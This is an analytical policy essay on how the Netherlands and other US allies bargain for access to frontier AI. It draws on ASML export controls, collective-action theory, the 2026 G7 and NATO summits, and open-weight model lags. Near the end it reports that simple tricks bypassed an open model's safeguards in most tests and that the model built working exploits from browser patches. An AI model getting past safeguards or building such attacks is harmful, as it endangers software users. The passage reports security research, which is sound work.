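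The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. The Dutch began requiring licences to export ASML's newer DUV machines that September, as The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports. They added two older models in September 2024, and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment*.

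In return, the Dutch government mainly got to make the licensing decisions itself. American officials licensed the two older machine models until the Dutch rule of September 2024, which let ASML apply to The Hague instead (ASML, 2024). Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* explains that this spared the company from filing in both countries. The United States had also restricted its own companies first, and it blacklisted a Chinese lithography firm that could have competed with ASML. But Washington made no public promise of AI models or chips in exchange.

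The Biden administration's abandoned chip rule would have let both the Netherlands and Ireland import advanced AI chips without limit, although Ireland has no monopoly comparable to ASML's. When Washington suspended foreign access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Dutch users got no exemption despite that monopoly. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June, while the suspension was still in force. He had come mainly to argue against another American demand.

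That demand is in the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill that U.S. senators from both parties introduced in April 2026. It would restrict more sales of DUV machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. Officials would have to brief Congress on "positive incentives" for allies, but the bill specifies none. If the Netherlands complied later, the Commerce Department could lift the American controls but would not have to. If the Netherlands then weakened its rules, the department would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of determining that it had done so.

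On 8 December both chambers of Congress included the measure, with a five-year limit, in their drafts of the annual defence bill (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Sjoerdsma flew to Washington again the next day. He had already told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

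The Dutch have a lot to lose. Gore-Langton reports that the machines the bill targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. JPMorgan expects a smaller loss, about 10 percent of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). China has also introduced rules that let it punish foreign companies for obeying American export controls. The Dutch government says Washington is contradicting itself by trying to stop sales of older machines while letting Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which only some of the newest machines can make. That complaint seems fair, since in 2022 the United States could at least say that it had accepted the costs of its own policy first.

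### Do American parts cancel Dutch leverage?

The light source in every EUV machine comes from a formerly American company in San Diego that ASML now owns. Washington also claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology or software under its foreign direct product rule. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, concludes that the dependence is lopsided. The Netherlands would struggle to replace American parts and markets, and less than 1 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from Europe. By contrast, Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, argue that Washington's need for Dutch cooperation gives Europe leverage.

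The American parts largely cancel Dutch leverage over sales to China. If The Hague refuses to block a sale, Washington can threaten to block it anyway. Bits&Chips (2023) reports that this threat hung over the 2023 talks. Dutch restraint is also an unusually secure return, because Washington can enforce much of it without Dutch help. But a great power has little reason to offer anything in exchange for something it can impose. The Netherlands can still make enforcement easier or harder, which may be why Washington has preferred an agreement.

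The Netherlands still has leverage over sales to TSMC and Intel, because American law can forbid ASML to sell a machine but cannot force it to deliver one without a Dutch licence. If the Dutch government refused those licences, the world could not expand its most advanced chip production for long, and American AI companies would suffer. Washington could retaliate by blocking the supply of light sources, which would leave ASML unable to build EUV machines for anyone. Both sides would be hurt, but the Netherlands would be hurt sooner, because its most valuable company would lose orders immediately while existing chip factories kept running. A Dutch government might credibly threaten to refuse licences in order to resist an extreme American demand, but hardly to get its ministries a better AI model.

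### How to make a return firmer

An ally can settle Washington's doubts most completely by delivering its side of the deal first, though it then bears the risk that Washington will not reciprocate. This works only for things that can be handed over all at once. South Korea cannot deliver ten years' worth of memory chips today, and chips made now would be outdated by 2036.

Joint ownership spreads the risk more evenly, as long as the partners really share control. But in 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for an allied AI project, because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. The Pentagon spent years replacing parts that Turkish companies made, but Turkey lost the aircraft after paying about $1.4 billion into the programme.

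Belfield also describes a technical way to share control. Chips for a large training run would start only after every partner had approved the job with a cryptographic key. This would give each partner a veto, which protects an ally much better than a minority stake. But the hardware needs more research, and it is hard to see why the United States would let Canada veto its training runs unless it badly needed something from Canada.

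Staged exchange already limits each side's losses in the Gulf deals, but it depends on both sides expecting to keep trading. Suppose that each year, each side loses 2 by sending a delivery and gains 3 by receiving one, so both gain 1 a year by cooperating. A side that takes a delivery without sending one gains an extra 2 that year but loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, those future losses add up to 9, and cheating leaves it worse off. If there is also a 50 percent chance each year that new technology will make the exchange pointless, the expected future loss falls to about 0.8, and cheating leaves it better off. The method therefore works well while AI progress is gradual but may fail when progress is rapid, which is when an ally most needs it. Smaller and more frequent deliveries would help, but some goods, such as lithography machines,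 can't be delivered in monthly parts.

Outside inspection helps with promises that are hard to check. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, but a late answer may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. An independent inspector might also have settled the dispute over the missing EUV machine, since ASML's own monitoring data did not convince Washington. But inspection can only reveal that an ally has changed its mind, not prevent it.

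Inspection would probably help most in the case of a country like Latvia, which has little to offer besides its conduct. Latvia could let outsiders check who uses its imported AI chips, so that Washington would not have to rely on a promise. But Washington can already demand similar checks as a condition of an export licence, so Latvia would be unlikely to get much in return.

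## Why neither the great powers nor their allies act together

Latvia might get better terms if it asked for access to advanced AI together with countries that have more to offer. The United States and China could also share the cost of spreading AI to poorer countries, since both would gain from a more stable world. A theory from the 1960s explains much of why neither kind of cooperation has made much progress.

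### Why a common interest is not enough

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argued that people with a common interest often will not work together to advance it, contrary to what many scholars had assumed. Suppose every producer in an industry wants a tariff on imports. The tariff would protect all of them, including those who gave nothing to the lobbying campaign. One small producer's contribution hardly affects the campaign's chances, so that producer does better to let the others pay. This is called free-riding, or enjoying a shared good while leaving others to provide it. Olson pointed out that even patriotism does not solve the problem, since no major modern state has been able to support itself on voluntary contributions.

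The problem arises with public goods, which Olson defined as goods that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. In a small group, one member may want the good enough to provide it alone. The others then have little reason to contribute.

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this to military alliances, using two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy 10 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 3. If they become allies, each unit protects both. Big Atlantis still buys 10, which gives Little Atlantis more than it would have bought for itself. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis therefore buys nothing. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because Big Atlantis ignores what an eleventh unit would be worth to its ally.

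NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fitted the theory. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 percent. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between the size of an economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, a moderate relationship with some large exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, partly because it was fighting to keep Angola.

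Better evidence comes from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these in fixed percentages, so a country with a 10 percent share got a whole pipeline for a tenth of its cost. The pattern was reversed for these projects, and smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income than bigger ones. Some also had the pipelines on their own territory, which gave them another reason to pay. Still, the same countries behaved very differently under different rules, so Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that lecturing allies about fairness was pointless for Americans. They recommended changing the incentives, either by splitting costs in fixed percentages or by uniting the smaller members.

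### Do allies free-ride on American AI?

The American complaint that NATO allies spend too little on defense could easily be extended to AI. Stanford's figures for 2025 put private AI investment at roughly 0.9 percent of output in the United States and less than 0.1 percent in all countries other than the United States and China. The ratio between those shares is larger than the ratio between the shares of output that the United States and Luxembourg spent on defense in 1964.

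The comparison is misleading because most of this money buys something its owners can withhold. A German bank that does not pay for an American model cannot use it. Investors in American AI companies, some of them Japanese or Emirati, expect a profit. A customer who pays the asking price is not free-riding, even if their government has never spent anything on training a model.

The complaint is fairer about benefits that reach everyone. If an American model finds a flaw in a common router and the manufacturer repairs it, Latvian networks become safer whether or not Latvia contributed. Allies can also benefit without contributing from published safety research, and from any American lead that deters China from attacking them. A government that wants allies to pay for these benefits could ask for a fixed share of the cost, as NATO did with its pipelines.

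Washington can also threaten to cut off allies' access to AI, a kind of threat it never really had in NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that the United States could not credibly threaten to stop defending Europe to make Europeans pay more, because it would lose too much if the Soviet Union took advantage. But the United States can cut off a model while leaving its troops where they are, as the suspension in June 2026 demonstrated. Doing so would still hurt the United States, since American forces use allied ports and power grids that need defending, but much less than abandoning an ally would.

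Free-riding could also be a problem if middle powers built a frontier model together. If they published its weights, a country that had paid nothing could use it as freely as one that had paid $50 billion. They could avoid this by giving access only to contributors, as Leicht proposes, but then they would withhold AI from poorer countries for much the same reason that Washington does.

### Why the great powers do not split the cost

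Suppose a programme to give the whole world access to useful AI would cost 8. It would make the world more stable, for example by improving health care and reducing resentment, and that stability would be worth 5 each to the United States and China. Neither country could stop the other from benefiting. If only one pays, it gets 5 − 8 = −3. If they split the cost, each gets 5 − 4 = 1.

| | China pays | China does not pay |
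|---|---|---|
| United States pays | Each gets 1 | United States −3, China 5 |
| United States does not pay | United States 5, China −3 | Each gets 0 |

The United States does better by staying out whether or not China contributes. If China contributes, the United States gets 5 by staying out and 1 by contributing. If China does not, those payoffs fall to 0 and −3. China is in the same position, so the programme never starts, although both countries would prefer it to having no programme.

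An enforceable agreement to split the cost would solve this problem between friendly countries, but rivalry can make even a fair split unattractive. In the earlier example of a shared system, the United States counted each unit of China's gain as a loss of 2, so a split that gives each country a gain of 1 is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to Washington. The result is negative whenever Washington counts each unit of China's gain as a loss of more than 1.

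Grieco's formula gives a more favourable result, because it penalises only the gap between the two gains, and here there is no gap. But an exactly equal split would be hard to arrange, since the programme has to run on somebody's chips and models. If it used American ones, the United States might gain another 2 in influence, for a total of 3. A Chinese government that gave the gap a weight of 0.5 would then value the deal at 1 − 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0 and have no reason to join. The two governments could spend years arguing over whose technology to use before they discussed the cost.

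In its March report, Chatham House (2026) blames the failure of international AI governance on the United States and China putting national advantage ahead of cooperation, which it says makes coordination "close to impossible". It advises governments to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how they would use the aftermath to reach agreement. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory partly supports this idea. They expected allies to stop leaving the work to each other in all-out war or extreme danger, as when Britain kept up its war effort after 1941 despite growing American help. But Britain and the United States had a common enemy, whereas Washington and Beijing might blame each other after an AI disaster.

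The same rivalry can also make each great power more generous. Suppose a smaller programme, limited to one great power's chosen partners, costs it 4 and brings it 2 in stability, for a net loss of 2. If the programme also brings 3 in influence that would otherwise go to the rival, the great power gains 1 overall (2 + 3 − 4) and will fund it without waiting for anyone else. Olson and Zeckhauser observed a similar pattern in foreign aid, which donors often concentrated on their present or former colonies.

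Competition for clients helps to explain why China promotes WAICO while the United States promotes Pax Silica, and why neither has proposed a joint programme. It will also tend to reward countries that might change sides, and to neglect both loyal allies and countries that neither great power needs. Kazakhstan has joined both groups and could still side with either power, so both have a reason to offer it something. Latvia is already firmly on the American side and gets no such attention.

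### Why allies sign separately

Allies face a similar problem when they bargain with Washington. Suppose several of them want access to frontier models and would each get 10 if they all held out for common terms. Washington offers a better deal to whichever ally signs first. That ally gets 12, and the others each get 4 because they have lost much of their leverage. If they all sign separately, each gets 6.

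| | Others hold out | Others sign separately |
|---|---|---|
| This ally holds out | 10 | 4 |
| This ally signs separately | 12 | 6 |

An ally gets 2 more by signing separately, whatever the others do. Every ally therefore signs, and each ends up with 6 when it could have had 10. Even a government content with 10 may sign, because it expects another to sign first and does not want to be left with 4.

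Repeated dealings could change this. Suppose that the allies negotiate every year and that once one of them breaks ranks, they never hold out together again. The first to sign gains 2 that year but loses 4 in each later year, getting 6 instead of 10. If it values each year at 90 percent of the year before, the later losses add up to 36. Even if each year had only a 50 percent chance of being followed by another round, holding out would still be worthwhile, since the expected loss would be about 3.3, more than the gain of 2.

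That is encouraging, but it assumes the first ally to sign has to bargain again later on worse terms. If its contract gives it 12 a year for as long as the technology matters, the other allies cannot punish it. Deals over data centres and long-term chip supplies are closer to such a contract than to an annual negotiation. Rapid AI progress would make the problem worse, because a country might care much more about access in the next two years than about its reputation in ten.

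A binding pact would work better. With a penalty of 3 for any ally that signed alone, signing would be worth 9 if the others held out and 3 if they did not. Holding out would then be better in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 2. It would be hard, however, to find someone to enforce the penalty. The European Union has courts and a common trade policy, but its members still make many of their own security decisions. Japan and Canada are under no comparable authority.

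### What the allies asked for at Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026, days after Washington had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, said the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Making China the elephant in the room'*).

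European leaders asked for much the same thing, access to advanced AI, in different ways. According to The National, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the American president and AI executives that it was in their "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models safely. She also presented Europe as a leading market for industrial AI, which was the closest she came to offering something in return. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted close coordination with Washington and said that all countries should be able to benefit from the technology, but admitted that Europe had to catch up. French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos so that Europeans could protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

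Macron also sought leverage by holding a call with China before the summit. Matt Pearl of CSIS described the call to Osmonbekov as an effort to "play China off of the U.S." The threat was rather weak because China had no model like Mythos to offer.

The main idea to come out of the talks was a "trusted partners" scheme, which would exempt a limited number of partners from the ban on foreign users. These partners could be countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that delegates had raised the scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner. Diplomats did not expect any formal statement about it.

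While Washington excludes all foreigners, Germany and Japan have the same complaint. If it instead gave access to a limited list of allies, each would have a reason to offer something extra for a place and to worry that the other would get one first. Al Majalla similarly argues that the scheme would rank America's allies by how much access they received. From Washington's point of view, the list also has a legitimate justification, since some allies protect sensitive technology better than others.

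The joint statement did not settle the matter. G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). They also agreed to share data and develop common standards for evaluating AI (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). These steps are useful, but they would not enable a French hospital to regain access to a model.

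Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) attributes the summit's modest results partly to its agenda, from which France had removed subjects the United States would not discuss, including broad rules for digital technology. It suggests that the other six members could have published their own declarations without asking Washington to sign. Macron preferred to keep President Trump involved, which was understandable when the war in Ukraine was also under discussion. This hinders bargaining over AI, because a European government that needs American help against Russia may rationally accept poor terms on AI to avoid an argument.

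After the summit, Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. Access to Fable 5 returned, but allies gained no new rights. In mid-July, Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme only as a reported initiative. By early December 2026, Washington did not appear to have published a list of partners or any rules for becoming one. Britain's temporary loss of early testing in September suggests that G7 membership gave little protection.

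Evian is only partial evidence for the theory. The allies had never formed a common position, so none of them visibly broke one there. They all asked for access, but none said publicly what they would jointly withhold if Washington refused. The G7 is also a poor place to organise such a threat, since the United States is a member.

### NATO and Britain's separate channel

NATO leaders met in Ankara three weeks later, on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported beforehand that many allies were worried about American control over access to frontier AI, but that the issue would barely feature in the official programme. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, said that AI was changing the threats the allies faced and that NATO had to adapt. Washington had meanwhile alternated between restricting Mythos and letting more allies use it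 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

NATO could handle this by funding a service that searches every member's networks for flaws, with each country paying a fixed percentage of the cost, as with the pipelines Olson and Zeckhauser describe. Estonia would get far more protection than its own contribution could buy, and the United States would get the burden-sharing it has long wanted. But the United States would lose the ability to favour particular allies, which it may value more than their money.

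Britain, one of the few countries that Washington first allowed to evaluate Mythos, has tried to keep this privileged position while also working with other countries. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would cooperate on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this would not come at the expense of Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with Washington.

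Britain's access came largely from having a respected testing institute, whose findings can help other countries too, so it would be somewhat unfair to see Britain as the ally that signs first and gets 12. Still, Britain has more to lose than France or Canada from joining a coalition that annoys Washington. But the September episode showed that Britain's 12 was not guaranteed, so a common position may look more attractive to London than it did in April.

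### Attempts to organise without Washington

Interest in cooperation among middle powers grew during 2026. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger together. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) said that other middle powers increasingly saw the need for cooperation and that Britain should help advance it. That was sound advice, but a country that sees the need for a common position may still prefer that others take the risk of holding it.

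Canada has been especially active. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted the country's AI alliance with Germany at a conference in September. In October a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the European Union to outline a "Middle Power Charter" at their summit in Montreal. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, compares the idea to the Atlantic Charter of 1941 and wants the new charter to cover shared technology as well as principles. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because the Atlantic Charter was a statement of aims and not a treaty.

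The broadest of these efforts was the Paris call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six government signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings. The United States, China, Britain, Germany and Japan were not among the original signatories.

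Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that nobody has explained how the declaration's commitments will be enforced. They may still do some good, since companies that publicly agree to outside testing will find it embarrassing to refuse later. But they are mainly promises about safety. They would not stop the Dutch government from making its own deal with Washington, and they specify no penalty if it did.

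None of these initiatives appears to have bound its members to negotiate together over access. Canada seems comfortable with looser arrangements. Its ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* why the country has chosen to build its own capacity and join coalitions issue by issue. Because members can leave such coalitions freely, they are easy to form but would struggle to hold out against a tempting American offer.

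Even the European Union, which comes closest to the union of smaller members that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended, has struggled to agree. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and Brookings cites the dispute as a sign of Europe's fragmentation. Brookings adds that countries fall back on a framework led by Washington when they have not built their own. Chatham House's article on Evian proposes a more ambitious alternative, a permanent alliance of market economies without the United States or China. The alliance would grow out of trade ties between the EU and the CPTPP, a trade pact whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain. Trade agreements at least have procedures for settling disputes and imposing penalties, though extending those procedures to AI would take years.

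Britain will have another opportunity when it hosts the G20, a larger group that includes China, in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but says that Britain needs the support of both great powers. The presidency might produce common safety rules, but the G20 is a poor setting for a joint bargain over access because the countries on the other side of that bargain would be taking part.

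A much smaller group would have a better chance. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of the important bottlenecks, and four governments could quickly notice if one of them broke an agreement. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection against nearby threats, and Washington could make its first offer to whichever felt most exposed. To keep that government from accepting, the four would need a penalty for leaving that outweighed anything Washington was willing to offer, and none of them appears to have proposed one.

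## How much do smaller allies lose when access is late or refused?

An ally that can get neither a firm promise from Washington nor a reliable coalition may have to do without the newest models for a while. How much it loses depends mainly on the frontier premium, which is how much better those models are than the alternatives. A refusal does little harm if a free model can do almost the same job, but the United States can ask for nearly anything in return for access if no other model comes close.

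### Four possible worlds

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment combined the frontier premium with the speed of AI progress to get four scenarios. Their "Chokepoint World" has fast progress and a large premium. The combinations in the table for the other three are inferred from their names. The consequences are inferred from how much each state would need the best model and how much the United States would need that state's supplies.

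| Scenario | Progress | Premium | State with a bottleneck | State without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Can trade supplies for access, perhaps only for a few years | Depends on American goodwill |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Has time to bargain for a high tier | Gets older or restricted models, but has time to adjust |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Earns well from its supplies and has less need to bargain with them | Can get good models cheaply, but must reorganise quickly to benefit |
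| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Has little need for leverage | Loses little from a refusal if it uses AI well |

In Chokepoint World, better models come mainly from enormous amounts of compute, and AI companies stop rivals from using their models' outputs to train cheaper ones. Export controls also keep China short of chips. The United States then has the motive and the ability to restrict its best systems.

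Winter-Levy and co-authors note that speed and premium are not independent, because progress that relies on compute may be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. If so, a small ally should give more weight to Chokepoint World than it would if the two were independent.

### How far behind the alternatives are

Nobody measures the frontier premium directly, because it depends on what a better model is worth to a particular user. Researchers instead measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score.

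On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so any single figure depends a lot on the date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

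Other measures of general ability give similar answers. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, against about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. In that data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

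2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open software, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest the gap is growing slightly, so an ally would be unwise to plan on this.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's measurements.

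Open-weight models also lag further in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry made the same backward comparison using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill. In October 2026, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a summer 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the 32-step attack it got only as far as a model almost seven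 months older. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would do against a well-guarded bank.

The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and then narrowed. AISI warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure shows no sign of further narrowing, although the two groups used different tests.

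All these estimates probably understate the true lag. Raschka measures from a closed model's public release, and acknowledges that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a measured lag of three months is really five for a foreign competitor. For example, selected companies had Mythos Preview from April, while ordinary customers had to wait until June for Fable 5.

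Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is probably because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

An ally refused the newest American models can sometimes use older ones instead of falling back on open-weight models. The June 2026 order covered two models, and foreigners could keep using older American ones. In that case, the ally loses the difference between the newest model and the best one it can still get, which may be only a few months old.

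### Does a few months' lead make a country richer?

Anton Leicht doubts that a short delay does much economic damage yet. In the interview with Reed, he gives the example of an American company whose AI identifies a better material a few months before a European company finds it. If both then need 24 months to bring a product to market, the head start hardly matters.

Leicht expects this to change as AI speeds up research and production. A company that builds a product sooner can also test it, feed the results back into its AI, and start on the next version sooner. The table shows how much more a follower loses from the same lag when everything moves faster. It assumes the follower does exactly what the leader does, three or six months later.

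| Time for the leader's output to double | Leader's advantage with a three-month lag | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 12% |
| 1 year | 19% | 41% |
| 6 months | 41% | 100% |

In the last row, a lag that companies would barely notice today leaves the follower with 50 to 71 percent of the leader's output. But each percentage stays the same as long as the speed of progress does. The advantage would compound as Leicht predicts only if progress kept accelerating or the leader turned its head start into something permanent.

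Patents are one way a short delay in access could cause a lasting loss. If American companies patent what their AI discovers, a European company that makes the same discovery three months later may have to pay for a licence for up to 20 years. This seems like the strongest version of Leicht's argument, although European governments control their own patent law and could limit such claims if they were willing to accept a trade dispute.

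Forethought is more optimistic because most of the factories, expertise and brands that AI must be combined with are outside the United States. Their owners' earnings depend on how much of the value AI companies keep, and producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small share.

Suppose that AI companies keep 20 percent of the value and that 70 percent of the other assets are abroad. Foreigners then get 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of the value. If a large frontier premium let the AI companies keep 60 percent, the foreign share would fall to 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent. These numbers are made up, but they show that owning the factories does not secure a large share of the value if one supplier has a model that the factories cannot do without.

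Forethought's argument also assumes that middle powers have access to frontier AI. It offers a reason to think that access might be enough to keep them economically relevant, not that they could do without it. Leicht and Forethought therefore disagree less than they seem to. A German factory that loses access to the best model still has its machines and customers, but it has to use an older model while an American competitor uses the new one.

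Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a historical reason to care less about who has the newest model. Ding argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions more by spreading general-purpose technologies throughout their economies than by leading in invention. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals by using machine tools in many industries and training large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them.

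With AI, wider use could easily outweigh a lag of a few months. Suppose an older model is worth 90 to each company that uses it and the newest is worth 100. A country where 60 percent of companies use the older model gets an average of 54 per company, while one where 30 percent use the newest gets 30. Falling prices also help countries that get access late. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes very large cost reductions once an open model can do a given task, although closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

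Leicht also thinks that how a country uses AI matters, and worries especially about labour laws. In Leicht's example, a government stops companies from dismissing or moving workers, which might keep unemployment at 5 percent for a year or two. Foreign competitors that reorganise around AI then drive those companies out of business, and unemployment rises to 15 percent. A country could do itself this kind of damage even with full access to the best models.

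History is a weaker guide if AI starts to improve itself, because earlier technologies never sped up their own invention. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow. It also says the leading powers will still depend on others for resources and will have trouble adopting AI themselves. Ding would expect a country to lose its lead through roughly this kind of trouble with adoption.

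Wide adoption also carries risks for an ally. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that relies on American or Chinese AI may face service restrictions, data theft and unfavourable terms of trade, while one that limits its use of frontier AI may fall behind economically and militarily. For most civilian work at present, weakness looks like the greater danger, because having to switch to an open-weight model would set a company back by months of AI progress, whereas never adopting AI would leave it with none of the benefits.

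### Why a short delay matters more for security

Once a good open-weight model is released, a bank that wants AI to answer customers can use it, but the people who defend the bank's network then face attackers who can download the same model on the same day.

AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders who have the best closed model can look for flaws before attackers have anything similar. An ally's preparation time is the lag minus its delay in getting access. If open-weight models are six months behind and the ally gets the closed model three months late, it has three months left. If the lag is four months, the same delay leaves it one month. The June 2026 suspension lasted 19 days, or about a tenth of a six-month lag.

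Early access can be worth a lot. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the companies and agencies with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the American government's testing centre also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable.

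An ally without early access still benefits when others repair software that everyone uses. But a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. It identified the flaws and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. An ally whose hospitals take a month to install updates is in danger even if American defenders found every flaw first. Americans also won't necessarily look for flaws in software that only the ally uses, such as a national tax system.

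In late October 2026, a wave of serious flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize" then, but is cautious about how much harm followed. The suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that week is weak evidence, since thefts have always been common in that industry. Reports that emergency cyber teams were under strain could even mean that the system was working, because more people were repairing flaws. But a small ally has few such specialists, and foreign experts will be busiest at home just when it needs them.

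Probably no one can keep AI's cyber abilities away from attackers for as long as a year, but a lag of several months gives defenders time to find a great many flaws, so it still matters who gets a model first. Some analysts think that withholding models from anyone is now pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. The warning came from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes it to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such abilities away from attackers.

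*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that the Canadian government got access to Mythos in early June 2026 and lost it before the middle of the month. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the US order a "massive wake-up call", though Cohere stands to gain if Canadians buy less American AI.

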